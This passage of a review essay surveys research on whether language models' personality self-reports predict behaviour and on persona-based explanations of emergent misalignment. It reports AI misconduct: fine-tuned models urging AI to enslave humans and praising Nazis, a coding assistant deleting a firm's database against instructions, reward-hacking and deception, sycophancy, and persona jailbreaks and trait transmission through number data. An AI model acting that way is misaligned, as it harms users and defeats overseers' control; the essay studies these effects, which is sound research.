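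No single trait matched the human direction clearly more often than chance. Agreeableness matched most often, at 62 per cent, and neuroticism least often, at 45 per cent. Most models were also close to chance, but three of the larger ones scored higher, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 64 per cent, GPT-4o at 68 per cent and Qwen3-235B at 82 per cent. Only the Qwen result was clearly above chance. One such result among twelve models could be luck, or it could mean that the link between self-report and behaviour gets stronger as models improve. The study cannot settle this, because its models are now old and it left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

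### An agreeable persona

Han and colleagues also told the models to be agreeable, using three prompting methods from earlier research. They then measured how well each score predicted whether a model had been given the persona, using a coefficient that is 0 when the score has no predictive value. The coefficient was between 3.6 and 4.4 for the models' ratings of their own agreeableness, but between −0.05 and 0.32 for sycophancy. Results were similar for a self-regulation persona, with coefficients of 2.2 to 2.9 for the questionnaire and −0.14 to 0.20 for risk-taking.

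In the abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, Han and colleagues write that personas have "little or inconsistent effect" on behaviour. The paper's introduction gives a single sycophancy coefficient of 0.03, far from significant, but its detailed results include at least one version of the prompt for which the effect was highly significant, though still small. People often summarise the finding as "the persona changed what the models said and not what they did", which is therefore a little too strong.

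Fitz and colleagues found a far larger effect on sycophancy with their low-conscientiousness prompt. But that prompt includes the word "unsure", which comes close to an instruction to back down, while an agreeable persona doesn't specify how to respond to a moral disagreement. Their questions also had right answers, whereas the moral dilemmas have none, so a model that changes its answer to a dilemma has conformed but has not necessarily become less accurate.

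The two results suggest that a persona reliably changes the behaviour it describes and has a weaker effect on other behaviour. That favours the sceptics, since a trait is supposed to affect behaviour beyond what is described. However, Fitz and colleagues found that extraverted personas, described as cheerful and talkative, became less truthful, which is evidence against the sceptics.

### Trouble with the scores themselves

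Questionnaire scores may also fail to predict behaviour because they are poor measurements whose results are not always repeatable. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models the Big Five questionnaire twice under the same combinations of temperature, seed and system prompt. If a model scored slightly higher than usual on openness under one combination, it should have done so again the second time. The correlation between the two occasions was 0.01 for openness and no higher than 0.10 for any trait. Yet a model that scored higher than another under one setting usually did so under the rest. The questionnaire can therefore distinguish between models quite consistently, even though the small changes in a model's scores from run to run are almost entirely unrepeatable.

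Another problem is socially desirable answering, which means choosing answers that make a good impression, as job applicants do when a personality test asks whether they are reliable. Aadesh Salecha and colleagues found a similar bias when language models answered Big Five surveys. Han and colleagues cite that work when they note that models rate themselves as unusually agreeable and low in neuroticism. An evaluator would find these scores reassuring. The bias may explain why so many assistants score near the favourable end of the scale.

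The most technical objection concerns measurement invariance. A questionnaire has this property if it measures the same thing in the same way in two groups. Without it, the two groups' scores are not comparable. Suppose people who call themselves talkative usually deny being reserved. A person who scores 3 out of 5 for extraversion is then somewhere in the middle. A model that agrees with every statement would call itself both talkative and reserved, and once the scorer reverses the second rating, it would also average 3. The two scores are equal, but the model's has nothing to do with sociability. Kocielnik and colleagues report that Tom Sühr and colleagues used factor analysis to test for measurement invariance, and that language models' answers failed the test.

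However, incoherent answers don't fully explain why trait scores fail to predict behaviour. When Kocielnik and colleagues gave the models personas to play, the Big Five answers were about as internally consistent as people's, with average values between 0.79 and 0.86, but the scores still mostly failed to predict what the models did.

### Self-ratings and reported failures

A larger study of self-description, *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (Prama, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026), had 22 models rate themselves from 0 to 100 between 464 pairs of opposites, such as orderly and chaotic. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which are newer than any in the two studies above. Members of the public had already rated 2,000 fictional characters on the same pairs in an online quiz, so the researchers could see which characters each model's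 self-ratings resembled.

The commercial models mostly described themselves as competent and kind. The characters closest to GPT-5.0 included Data, the scrupulous android in *Star Trek*, and Janet, the all-knowing helper in *The Good Place*. Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-32B resembled Theon Greyjoy, who betrays his foster family in *Game of Thrones*, and "genocidal" was among the model's leading traits. Few people would take that rating as a warning that the model is planning a genocide, but an evaluator who dismisses it needs a reason to accept GPT-5.0's description of itself as kind.

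One possible reason is that the commercial models' answers fit together. The researchers predicted each of a model's ratings from its other 463, using how traits go together in the fictional characters. The predictions correlated with the actual ratings at 0.76 to 0.87 for the commercial models and below 0.5 for the open ones. For Llama 4, whose ratings described it as kind and respectful but also traitorous and ferocious, the correlation was 0.08. But coherent answers may only mean that a model has learned to write a consistent character.

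Prama and colleagues argue that models' conduct differs from their self-descriptions. They point out that models rate themselves as knowledgeable, although lawyers have submitted court papers citing cases that ChatGPT invented. They also cite a company founder's report from April 2026 that a coding assistant running on Claude deleted his firm's main database in nine seconds, despite a written instruction never to run destructive commands unasked. They argue that the same training produces both these failures and the flattering self-ratings.

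That explanation is plausible, but the study does not test it, because the researchers gave the 22 models no behavioural tasks. The incidents show that a model that calls itself careful can do something reckless, but so can a careful person. Testing whether the self-ratings predict behaviour would require comparing how often the models that call themselves careful make such mistakes with how often the others do. The study is best read as good evidence about how models portray themselves and as a reason to run that comparison.

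### Asking about one behaviour instead of a trait

Kocielnik and Han, who co-led the first study, later questioned its result. Broad traits only weakly predict single acts even in people, so the failure might be due to the Big Five rather than to self-report. The study also ran the questionnaire and the tasks in separate conversations, so a model could not act on what it had just said. In the follow-up, Kocielnik and colleagues changed these conditions one at a time.

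They replaced the Big Five with questions based on the psychologist Icek Ajzen's 1991 theory of planned behaviour. The theory holds that the best predictor of whether someone will do a particular thing is whether she intends to do it. Her intention depends on her attitude to the act, the pressure she feels from others (the "subjective norm") and whether she thinks she can do it ("perceived behavioural control"). The questions therefore name the act and the situation. A Big Five questionnaire might ask whether the respondent is cautious, while this one asks whether she intends to turn over cards carefully in this card game. In people, intentions measured this way correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

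For each of the same four tasks, the researchers wrote two policies for how to approach it. For the sycophancy task, these were to judge independently and to defer when uncertain. A model rated its agreement with statements about one policy from 1 to 7, then did the task in the same conversation. The prompt did not tell it to be consistent. The researchers then scored how closely its behaviour followed that policy. With 27 combinations of settings and two policies, this gave about 54 pairs of ratings and behaviour scores per model and task. They calculated the correlation between the two for each of the eleven models and averaged the results.

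Next, they replaced the specific questions with the Big Five questionnaire, again in the same conversation as the task. Then they moved the questions and the task into separate conversations with matching settings. The table gives the average correlations. For the Big Five, it shows the trait that correlated best with each task, and a positive number means the link ran in the expected direction.

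| Task | Specific questions, same conversation | Specific questions, separate conversations | Best Big Five trait, same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.03 |

Answers to the specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behavior on the first three tasks when both were in the same conversation, which is within the human range. Including the implicit-bias task lowers the average to 0.25. The researchers justify excluding it by saying that Ajzen's theory covers deliberate acts, while this task is meant to catch associations that people cannot control. The Big Five did no better than noise. Of 88 correlations between a trait and a task, three were significant, which is fewer than would be expected by chance, and two of those were in the wrong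 direction.

Individual models varied widely around these averages. In the same conversation, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an overall correlation of 0.75, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the same company, had a correlation of −0.53, meaning it tended to act against its stated intentions. In separate conversations, only Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.65) and Llama 3.3 70B (0.66) kept a clearly positive correlation. Qwen3-235B, which had matched the human pattern best in the first study, dropped from 0.72 to −0.14.

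### The questionnaire as a prompt

Priming explains the collapse on sycophancy. Psychologists use the term for the influence of what a person has just seen or done on what they do next. A language model bases each new word on everything already in the conversation, so a questionnaire and the model's own answers to it can prime it strongly.

In tests by Kocielnik and colleagues, models described themselves in much the same way while their behaviour changed with what came earlier in the conversation. On average, the models changed almost none of their answers to match an opposing opinion when they had just been asked about judging independently. They changed 43 per cent after being asked about deferring if uncertain, and 55 per cent in a fresh conversation with no questionnaire. Their self-reports for this task were fairly similar whether or not the task followed, with a correlation of 0.59.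 The corresponding correlation for behaviour was −0.02.

A questionnaire can change a model's behaviour without mentioning that behaviour. After the Big Five questionnaire, which does not refer to sycophancy, the models changed only 17 per cent of their answers. It also made them take more risk. They turned over an average of 13.2 cards, compared with 8.9 in a fresh conversation.

An evaluator who asks a model whether it flatters people and then tests it for flattery in the same chat may see almost none, and approve for release a model that gives in to more than half of its users' objections elsewhere. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore recommend asking and testing in separate conversations. The result also suggests a simple way to reduce sycophancy, since a few questions about independent judgement reduced it greatly. But their tasks immediately followed the questionnaire, so it is unknown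 how long the effect would last in a real conversation.

On the implicit bias task, by contrast, the models' answers were almost the same in both kinds of conversation, presumably because training had fixed the associations. Kocielnik and colleagues describe the correlation of −0.59 as an inversion, in which stronger intentions to be unbiased go with more stereotyped answers. They compare it to people whose efforts to suppress a prejudice backfire.

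The negative correlation has a simpler reading. Suppose a model gives the same stereotyped answers every time. It strongly endorses the policy of unbiased judgement, which its answers violate, and gives weaker endorsement to the policy of fast, intuitive judgement, which they happen to follow. The correlation between endorsement and compliance is then strongly negative, even though the amount of bias never changes. When the researchers compared the two policies using the raw bias scores, the correlation was weakly positive, at 0.16. The stated intentions probably had no effect on the bias, which makes this about as clear a case of empty self-description as these studies contain.

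### What the high correlations measure

The use of two policies also affects the positive results, so they need similar care. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that a model's 54 pairs of numbers for sycophancy or honesty form two clumps when plotted, one for each policy. The correlation therefore mostly reflects the difference between the clumps, and it is high if the model both prefers one policy and follows that policy more closely. Within a clump, runs with higher ratings do not reliably show different behaviour.

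The researchers checked this by matching runs with the same settings and testing whether a larger difference in endorsement between the two policies went with a larger difference in behaviour. The correlation fell from 0.47 to −0.02 for sycophancy but rose from 0.22 to 0.46 for risk-taking, the only task in which the points form a slope instead of two clumps. The weakest correlation in the same-conversation results, 0.22 for risk-taking, may therefore be the most genuine, although it fell to 0.12 when the task moved to a separate conversation.

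Honesty looks like the best evidence that a self-report can reveal something lasting, because its correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53 in separate conversations. But most of this comes from three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.3 70B, which had correlations between 0.86 and 0.97. Seven of the other eight were at 0.15 or below. The two honesty policies, to give well-calibrated confidence ratings and to keep one's confidence stable, are also not opposites, and no single measure of behaviour covers both. A constant gap between the two scores could produce a correlation that persists in any conversation. Kocielnik and colleagues call this case provisional.

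Even if the specific questions worked perfectly, the usefulness claim would still be in doubt, because an evaluator who knows which behaviour to ask about can usually test it directly. For simple tasks, asking instead saves very little money, although low cost is the usual argument for it. The main experiment by Kocielnik and colleagues cost about $200 in model fees, including all its behavioural tasks. A questionnaire might save more when the behaviour in question is an assistant's conduct over several days with access to a company's computers, but none of these experiments tests anything close to that.

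### Repeated runs are not individuals

The most serious limit of both studies is that they mainly examine variation within each model. Suppose a psychologist gives the same woman a personality test 27 times. Her agreeableness score varies by about a tenth of a point, and he finds that she doesn't flatter people more on the days when it is slightly higher. This tells him very little about whether agreeable people flatter more than disagreeable people, because he has studied only one person. The human correlations the researchers use for comparison come from differences between people.

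The runs in these experiments differed in temperature, random seed and a bland system prompt, such as one telling the model that it is a helpful assistant. Few people would call the resulting differences personality. They were also tiny. In Kocielnik and colleagues' data, a typical model's agreeableness scores had a standard deviation (roughly, the usual distance from the average) of 0.13 on a five-point scale. The differences hardly ever recurred when the questionnaires were repeated, so the scores had little chance of correlating with anything else.

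The near-zero results for the Big Five therefore don't refute the prediction claim as most people understand it, that a more agreeable model behaves differently from a less agreeable one. Han and colleagues' finding that only 52 per cent of links ran in the human direction has the same weakness, because they fitted their statistics separately for each model, to 27 runs that differed in the same minor ways. This also affects the positive results. A human correlation of 0.47 between intention and behaviour means that people with stronger intentions act on them more often than others do, whereas the average of 0.40 within models mostly means that a model's behaviour changed with the wording of the policy.

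Personas partly solve the problem because they produce larger differences. Kocielnik and colleagues repeated their experiment with thirty short character descriptions, including a bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians and a retired Saudi businessman. The openness scores varied more, and their correlation between occasions rose from 0.01 to 0.61. The answers to the specific questions also became more consistent. These improvements mostly did not extend to behaviour in separate conversations. The correlation for sycophancy rose only from −0.07 to 0.09, the one for honesty fell from 0.53 to 0.38, and none of the nine models that had lost the link regained it.

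This is better evidence for the sceptics than anything from the bland prompts, but it fairly tests only part of the Big Five. Conscientiousness scores still failed to repeat, at 0.06, and agreeableness reached only 0.17. Openness had by far the most repeatable scores. When the questionnaire and the card game were in the same conversation, openness correlated with risk-taking at 0.21, which is in the expected direction and about as large as such correlations get in people. The researchers call the rise from 0.06 to 0.21 suggestive. It is one result among several, and priming could explain it, but it is odd that the best-measured trait also gave the most human-looking result.

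### Comparing models with one another

Kocielnik and colleagues report some comparisons between models in an appendix, and these look different from the headline result. Models with higher average neuroticism took less risk, as more neurotic people do, with a standardised slope of 0.63, which can be read roughly like a correlation. More conscientious models had better honesty scores, with a slope of 0.68, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.26 to 1.63. For agreeableness and sycophancy, the slope was −0.27, with an interval from −0.92 to 0.38. Models with higher openness showed more implicit bias, the opposite of the expected result.

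Eleven models are far too few to decide between these possibilities, and with eight such slopes, one or two could easily look significant by chance. The appendix's claim that differences in self-report are useful for choosing between models therefore goes beyond the evidence. The main text's claim that the Big Five does not predict behaviour at all in this design is justified for runs of a single model, but it leaves open whether a model that describes itself as agreeable flatters more than one that does not.

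*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) addresses that question more directly. It compares 25 models on four traits by turning questionnaire statements into situational judgement tests, which describe a situation and ask for a course of action. A statement about speaking up, for example, might become a meeting in which a colleague has made a mistake. A model's rank by self-report often failed to predict its rank by behaviour. The scenarios concern the same conduct as the statements, so a difference in subject matter can't explain the mismatch.

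*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* also collected people's judgements about the scenarios, which helps to interpret the mismatches. If nearly everyone favours the bold choice, a model that calls itself cautious but acts boldly has not necessarily described itself wrongly, since a cautious person might do the same. Taking this into account is a fairer test of the self-reports than simply counting mismatches.

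This is the most relevant evidence against the prediction claim for default characters, because it compares models with one another, as an evaluator would. It is not conclusive, because the study reports only that self-reports frequently fail, and 25 models are too few to rule out a link as weak as those found in people. Choosing an option in a written scenario is also close to self-description. A model might pick the brave option there but back down when a real user objects.

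One remaining defence is that the models were asked about the wrong traits. Human traits summarise differences between people, and models may differ from each other in other ways. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*, tried to answer this objection with a questionnaire based on what language models do. He wrote 300 items on twelve possible dimensions of their behaviour (240 rating statements and 60 scenario-based items), gave them to 25 models and used factor analysis to find which answers went together. The resulting scores did not predict behaviour either. This is a preprint by a single independent researcher, so others should repeat the work before anyone relies on it. If the result holds up, a better list of traits will not be enough, and evaluators will have to find a way to measure a model's character without asking it.

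## The case that character matters but human questionnaires miss it

A model can have a character that matters even if it describes itself inaccurately. Some researchers hold that training gives an assistant a character that shapes what it does, even in situations the training never covered. They look for this character in the model's behaviour and internal activity instead of its questionnaire answers.

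### One character out of many

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), which Anthropic published in February 2026, is the fullest statement of this view. Its argument starts with pre-training, in which a model learns to continue text. To continue a story about a man whose friend asks him for a reference for a job he secretly wants himself, a model needs some representation of the man's motives. Pre-training therefore teaches a model to enact a great many characters, much as an author does. Post-training then selects one of them and refines it. Marks and colleagues call this default character the Assistant, and argue that an AI assistant mostly behaves as the Assistant would.

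The paper says that others had the idea first. The idea is useful because it predicts an effect of training. When developers reward a reply, the training should make the Assistant generally more like the sort of character who would give it, not just better at that reply.

Some odd behaviour fits this picture. Claude writes about "our ancestors" when it explains why people crave sugar, and a Claude model that ran a vending business told a customer it was wearing a navy blazer. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that its goal was to make paperclips. It is hard to see why post-training would reward any of this, but people often write about their ancestors and their clothes, and making paperclips is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI.

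If the view is right, it also explains how questionnaires could fail. A novelist can write a coward who calls himself brave, and readers learn more about him from what he does in danger than from what he says. An agreeableness score would likewise reflect what the AI's character says about itself, which may not match how it acts.

### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence is a result that surprised the researchers who found it. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the reply didn't mention. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on new programming tasks. In reply to harmless questions unrelated to code, it also told people that AI should enslave humans,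 gave violent or illegal advice and praised Nazi ideology.

The researchers call this emergent misalignment. They measured it with eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and had another model score the answers for harm. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time after the training and never before it. The newer GPT-4.1 gave them about 50 per cent of the time, while weaker models almost never did.

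Three comparisons help narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned. Neither did models trained to comply with harmful requests, which suggests that the effect is different from losing the ability to refuse. The most informative comparison used the same insecure code but changed the request so that the user asked for the flaws, for example to teach a class. These models did not become broadly misaligned either. Since the code was identical, Betley and colleagues suspect that the apparent intent behind it makes the difference. Persona selection predicts this result, because someone who slips a flaw into a stranger's program is probably malicious, while someone who writes one at a teacher's request is probably just helpful.

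Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a model that had only been pre-trained, so post-training does not create it. This also fits the character explanation, because a model should already have learned the malicious characters during pre-training.

However, the new character did not carry over equally to every situation. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on number sequences, often including numbers such as 666, from a model instructed to be evil. The resulting misalignment was strongest when the questions resembled the training data in format. Asking the insecure-code models to answer in the form of Python code raised the rate of misalignment and revealed it in some models that had shown none before. A person's malice wouldn't increase with a request to reply in Python, and even GPT-4o after the insecure-code training answered acceptably about four times in five.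 The simplest version of the view, in which training swaps a good character for a bad one, is therefore incomplete. Betley and colleagues leave the cause open and add that their questions may not predict harm in practice.

### Persona vectors

If training changes a model's character, something inside the model should change too. In 2025 Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues proposed a way to find that change using what they called persona vectors. The method uses the same kind of subtraction as the earlier steering experiments with Myers-Briggs types.

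To find a vector for sycophancy, researchers put the same questions to a model under instructions to flatter the user and under instructions not to. The vector is the difference between the average internal activity **h**, a long list of numbers, in the two sets of answers:

**v** = (average **h** with the trait) − (average **h** without it)

In a toy model with two numbers, if the average is (3, 1) with flattery and (1, 1) without it, subtracting the second from the first gives **v** = (2, 0). The subtraction should mostly cancel out anything the two sets of answers share, such as their subject.

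A researcher can use the vector **v** to monitor or steer a model without asking the model about itself. To monitor it, she calculates how far the model's activity extends in the direction of **v** during an ordinary conversation. To steer it, she adds a multiple of **v** to that activity to strengthen the trait, or subtracts one to weaken it.

Chen and colleagues found persona vectors for "evil", sycophancy and the tendency to invent facts. According to a summary by Marks and colleagues, adding these vectors caused the matching behaviour. System prompts, examples within a conversation and further training all shifted models along the same vectors, which suggests that prompted personas and trained characters have something in common. Betley and colleagues report that adding or subtracting persona vectors, either during training or while a model runs, also changes the amount of emergent misalignment.

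### A "toxic persona" in GPT-4o

A persona vector captures only a trait that the researcher chose in advance. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) searched without choosing a trait first. They used a sparse autoencoder, which broke GPT-4o's internal activity down into 2.1 million features, only a few of which are active at any moment. They compared the features' activity before and after training the model on bad code or bad advice, took the thousand that had increased most, and steered the model with each. Ten of them controlled misalignment most strongly.

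The strongest of the ten features is called the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats it responds to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed such answers. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, including satire that recommends reckless schemes. A model trained on terrible advice may therefore have shifted partly towards an immoral character and partly towards a sarcastic one.

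This research also gives some support to the usefulness claim. When only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, the toxic persona feature had clearly risen but the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose only when the share of bad data reached 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. Another model, which had learned to cheat on programming problems, also scored zero on the main misalignment test, although the feature was more active and other tests found more deception. Watching the feature would have given an evaluator a warning that the main test did not. But Wang and colleagues knew which misbehaviour they were looking for when they selected the feature, and they say that finding an unknown problem this way would be harder.

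The misalignment was easy to undo. About 120 examples of secure code brought the score down to 0.1 per cent, and correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, brought it down to 0.5 per cent. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviour remained slightly above its original level. If a character can change this quickly in both directions, it is much less settled than a person's.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated this kind of search in four open-weight models, whose internal values anyone can download. Training on misaligned data strengthened features for deception, manipulation, sarcasm and jailbreak personas and weakened features for the assistant's own identity. Steering with single features produced misaligned answers in up to 62 per cent of cases. The team then searched a million web documents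 from a pre-training collection for text that matched the features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This is useful evidence that the characters come from human writing. The evidence also comes from a different group, which matters because Jack Lindsey of Anthropic co-wrote the persona selection essay, the original work on persona vectors and the Assistant Axis study discussed below.

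### The Assistant Axis

All these experiments start from a bad trait. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instead studied where the default character sits among all the others. They had three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, from editor and tutor to ghost and swarm. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under five prompts, giving 1,200 answers. The researchers averaged the model's internal activity for each role, then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these averages differed most.

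The main direction was nearly the same in all three models. Bards, ghosts and tricksters lie at one end, and reviewers, analysts and consultants lie at the other, near the default character. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis as the mean activity of the default character minus the mean activity over the roles that the models fully played.

This is probably the best evidence that human questionnaires measure the wrong thing. When the team repeated the analysis with 240 traits instead of roles, the main direction ran from conscientious, methodical and calm to flippant, mercurial and bitter. A Big Five questionnaire would split those traits among conscientiousness, neuroticism and agreeableness. If personas differ mainly in how much they resemble an assistant, five separate scores are a clumsy way to describe them. But the analysis covers the roles that one model can play,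 and assistants might differ from each other in other ways. The persona directions also account for only 19 to 34 per cent of the variation in internal activity during ordinary chats.

To see whether models stay in character, the researchers had other AI systems play users in a hundred conversations on each of four subjects, with up to fifteen turns per conversation. The models stayed near the Assistant end when they helped with coding and writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept them near that end. Emotional confessions moved them away, as did demands that the models describe their own experience or write in a particular voice.

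Lu and colleagues call this persona drift. The user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in a model's position on the axis, but hardly predicted the change from one reply to the next. The model seems to respond mostly to what it has just read, rather than sliding slowly as the name suggests. In one conversation, a jailbreak made Qwen start out as a corrupt information broker, and a series of ordinary how-to questions brought it back towards the default character.

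A reply's position on the axis is somewhat related to harm. The researchers gave Qwen a role and an unrelated first question, then asked a harmful one, such as how to run a ransomware attack. The further the first reply was from the Assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Replies near the Assistant end were very rarely harmful. But "angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the Assistant, and the demon gave harmful answers more often. The axis therefore measures distance from a safe character, and an evaluator can't use it to determine whether a character far from the Assistant is dangerous.

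Lu and colleagues then tried to keep models in character with a method they call activation capping. At certain layers, they replace the activity **h** with

**h** − **v** · min(⟨**h**, **v**⟩ − τ, 0)

Here **v** is the Assistant Axis with its length set to 1, ⟨**h**, **v**⟩ is the model's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the model is at 8, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the model is at 3, the minimum is −2, and the formula raises the position to 5. Ordinary steering is always applied, whereas this formula changes the activity only when the position falls below τ. The researchers set τ at roughly the average position of the default character.

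With the best settings, capping cut harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent in Qwen and Llama, without lowering scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics or emotional intelligence. It also changed replies in longer conversations. For example, Llama encouraged a simulated user who wanted to leave the world behind, but with capping it treated the messages as signs of serious distress.

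The reduction is large, but the jailbreaks had worked between 65 and 89 per cent of the time, so at least a quarter would still succeed. The team also seems to have chosen the settings with the same tests it reports, which tends to make results look somewhat better than they would on new tests. None of the three models was among the leading systems even at the time, and none used step-by-step reasoning. Still, the result supports the causal claim. The intervention only held the model near its default character, without mentioning ransomware or suicide, and several kinds of harmful behaviour became less common.

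### From a direction to a trait

Making a model sycophantic by adding the sycophancy vector doesn't establish that the model has a trait of sycophancy. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, an audit from July 2026, shows why. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) computed persona vectors for 53 traits, including the Big Five, in two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. A judge model rated how strongly each answer showed the trait, from 0 to 100.

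A trait counted as natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and the strongest steering added no more than 10 points. A steerable trait started below 70 and rose by at least 10 points with steering. A trait was intractable if steering failed to raise it, or if the model would not produce the examples needed to compute a steering vector.

| Traits | Number | Qwen3-8B: natural / steerable / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: natural / steerable / intractable |
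|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist's manner | 17 | 6 / 10 / 1 | 6 / 10 / 1 |
| General style and disposition | 19 | 3 / 16 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4 (without "evil") |
| Primary-school teaching | 8 | 6 / 2 / 0 | 7 / 1 / 0 |
| Autonomous tasks | 9 | 9 / 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 / 0 |

Steering worked best on traits the models did not normally show, such as exaggeration, invention of facts and sycophancy. It hardly changed the traits they did show. A strong response to steering therefore suggests that a model could acquire a trait, and if anything that it doesn't have much of it yet. This follows partly from the definitions, since a trait that already scores 95 can't rise by more than 5 points.

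The labels for natural traits have a different problem. Both models counted as naturally ethical and resourceful in autonomous tasks based on how they said they would proceed in a described situation. Such answers are close to the self-descriptions that failed to predict behaviour in the questionnaire studies. A psychologist's judgements of which therapist traits are desirable matched the audit's results on 16 of 17 traits, which shows that the models write what a good therapist would write.

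"Evil" was the most difficult case because the ordinary gpt-oss-20b refused to produce evil examples. Zeng and colleagues instead took the vector from a version trained to be amoral and added it to the original. The original's average evil score rose to 62 on a scale from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 44. A spread that large means that most answers were either very evil or not evil at all. Making the original model evil with another model's vector does not show that it was evil before.

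It is also unclear what the vectors contain. Zeng and colleagues did not compare them with random vectors of the same size, which would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model in any direction. They cite a mathematical proof that steering experiments can't identify a unique vector for a behaviour. Because the examples come from prompts that tell a model to play a part, the difference between the averages may include theatrical style as well as the trait.

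*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) sets a higher standard. It extracts persona directions before misaligning any model, compares its interventions with random controls of matching size, and includes a test that separates persona from style. Extracting the directions first matters because a direction found beforehand can predict misalignment, whereas one found in a model that already misbehaves may only describe it.

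It is reasonable to claim that a model has a trait if a direction in its activations associated with that trait meets three conditions. The direction should be active in ordinary use without steering, it should predict behaviour in new situations, and subtracting it should reduce that behaviour more than subtracting a random direction does. The toxic persona feature comes fairly close to meeting these conditions in models after bad training, since it becomes more active without steering and subtracting it suppresses the misalignment. The evidence is much weaker for the default character of an assistant that hasn't had such training.

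Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, try to score a model's default character on the Big Five from its internal activity. For each trait, they prompt the model to show the trait, to avoid it and to answer neutrally. They have a judge score the first two sets of answers, then measure how far the neutral activity lies along the line from avoiding the trait to showing it. The model's score lies the same fraction of the way between the judge's two scores. For agreeableness, if the judge gives the disagreeable answers 10 and the agreeable ones 90, and the neutral activity lies three-quarters of the way along the line, the model scores 10 + 0.75 × 80 = 70.

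These scores reportedly change much less than questionnaire scores when the wording changes, which supports the measurement claim. But both ends of the scale come from role-play, so a model's score depends on its role-playing skill as well as its default behavior. Two models that behave the same by default would get different scores if one played "extremely agreeable" convincingly and the other sounded only mildly agreeable.

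### Other explanations of emergent misalignment

A model that writes insecure code and praises Nazis may have lost some of its ability to keep characters apart, rather than adopted a villain's character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) tested this possibility on four models, comparing the original of each with a version trained on secure code and a version trained on insecure code. Every version played 100 different people and answered a 30-item questionnaire about moral values ten times as each person.

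After training, the models could no longer play other people as they had before, which suggests that training had not replaced only the default character. GPT-4o's characters became more extreme, choosing the lowest or highest rating in 19 per cent of answers originally, 48 per cent after secure code and 73 per cent after insecure code. Repeated answers from the same character also became less consistent, by an average of 75 per cent across the four models after insecure code, though secure code also caused most of this effect, with a loss of 60 per cent. In Qwen3, the internal activity for 1,000 personas varied along fewer directions after insecure code.

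The models had not simply become less able. None lost a statistically detectable amount of general knowledge, and GPT-4o could still look up numbers in a table perfectly. Costa and Vicente think the Assistant can move towards a darker character while the model's portrayals of all characters become cruder. But a sarcastic character might also caricature the people it plays, and looking up numbers wouldn't reveal that. The villain explanation might therefore account for some of the evidence for collapse.

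In the study, the researchers gave GPT-4o the Big Five Inventory as it played a hundred personas. The differences between the personas' answers grew by 88 per cent after training on insecure code and by 1 per cent after training on secure code. The human personality test did detect the damage, but in the spread of answers across personas, which a single profile of the default character would not have shown.

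Another possibility is that no character is involved. Betley and colleagues suggest that the same internal features may drive many kinds of harmful behaviour, so training that strengthens those features for insecure code would make the other behaviours more likely too. Such features could represent bad answers without representing a character who would give them. Costa and Vicente cite work which found that training can produce broad misalignment more easily than misbehaviour confined to one task. The controls in which users requested insecure code are evidence against the simplest version of this idea, because the code was equally bad. The toxic persona feature's link to quotations from unpleasant characters is also evidence against it. However, researchers chose the feature's name after looking at examples, and a general nastiness feature might respond to the same quotations.

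The hardest case for persona selection involves numbers. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* repeats the experiment with number sequences in a stricter form. A version of GPT-4.1 that had become misaligned through training on insecure code generated the sequences, and the researchers deleted any that contained 666, 911 or other numbers with bad associations. Training on the remaining numbers could still make a model misaligned. Persona selection explains the effect of training data by the sort of character who would write it, but a reader can learn nothing about anybody's morals from a list of harmless numbers. Some of what passes from one model to another must do so in a way that the theory doesn't describe, even if the result looks like a change of character.

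### What may lie behind the character

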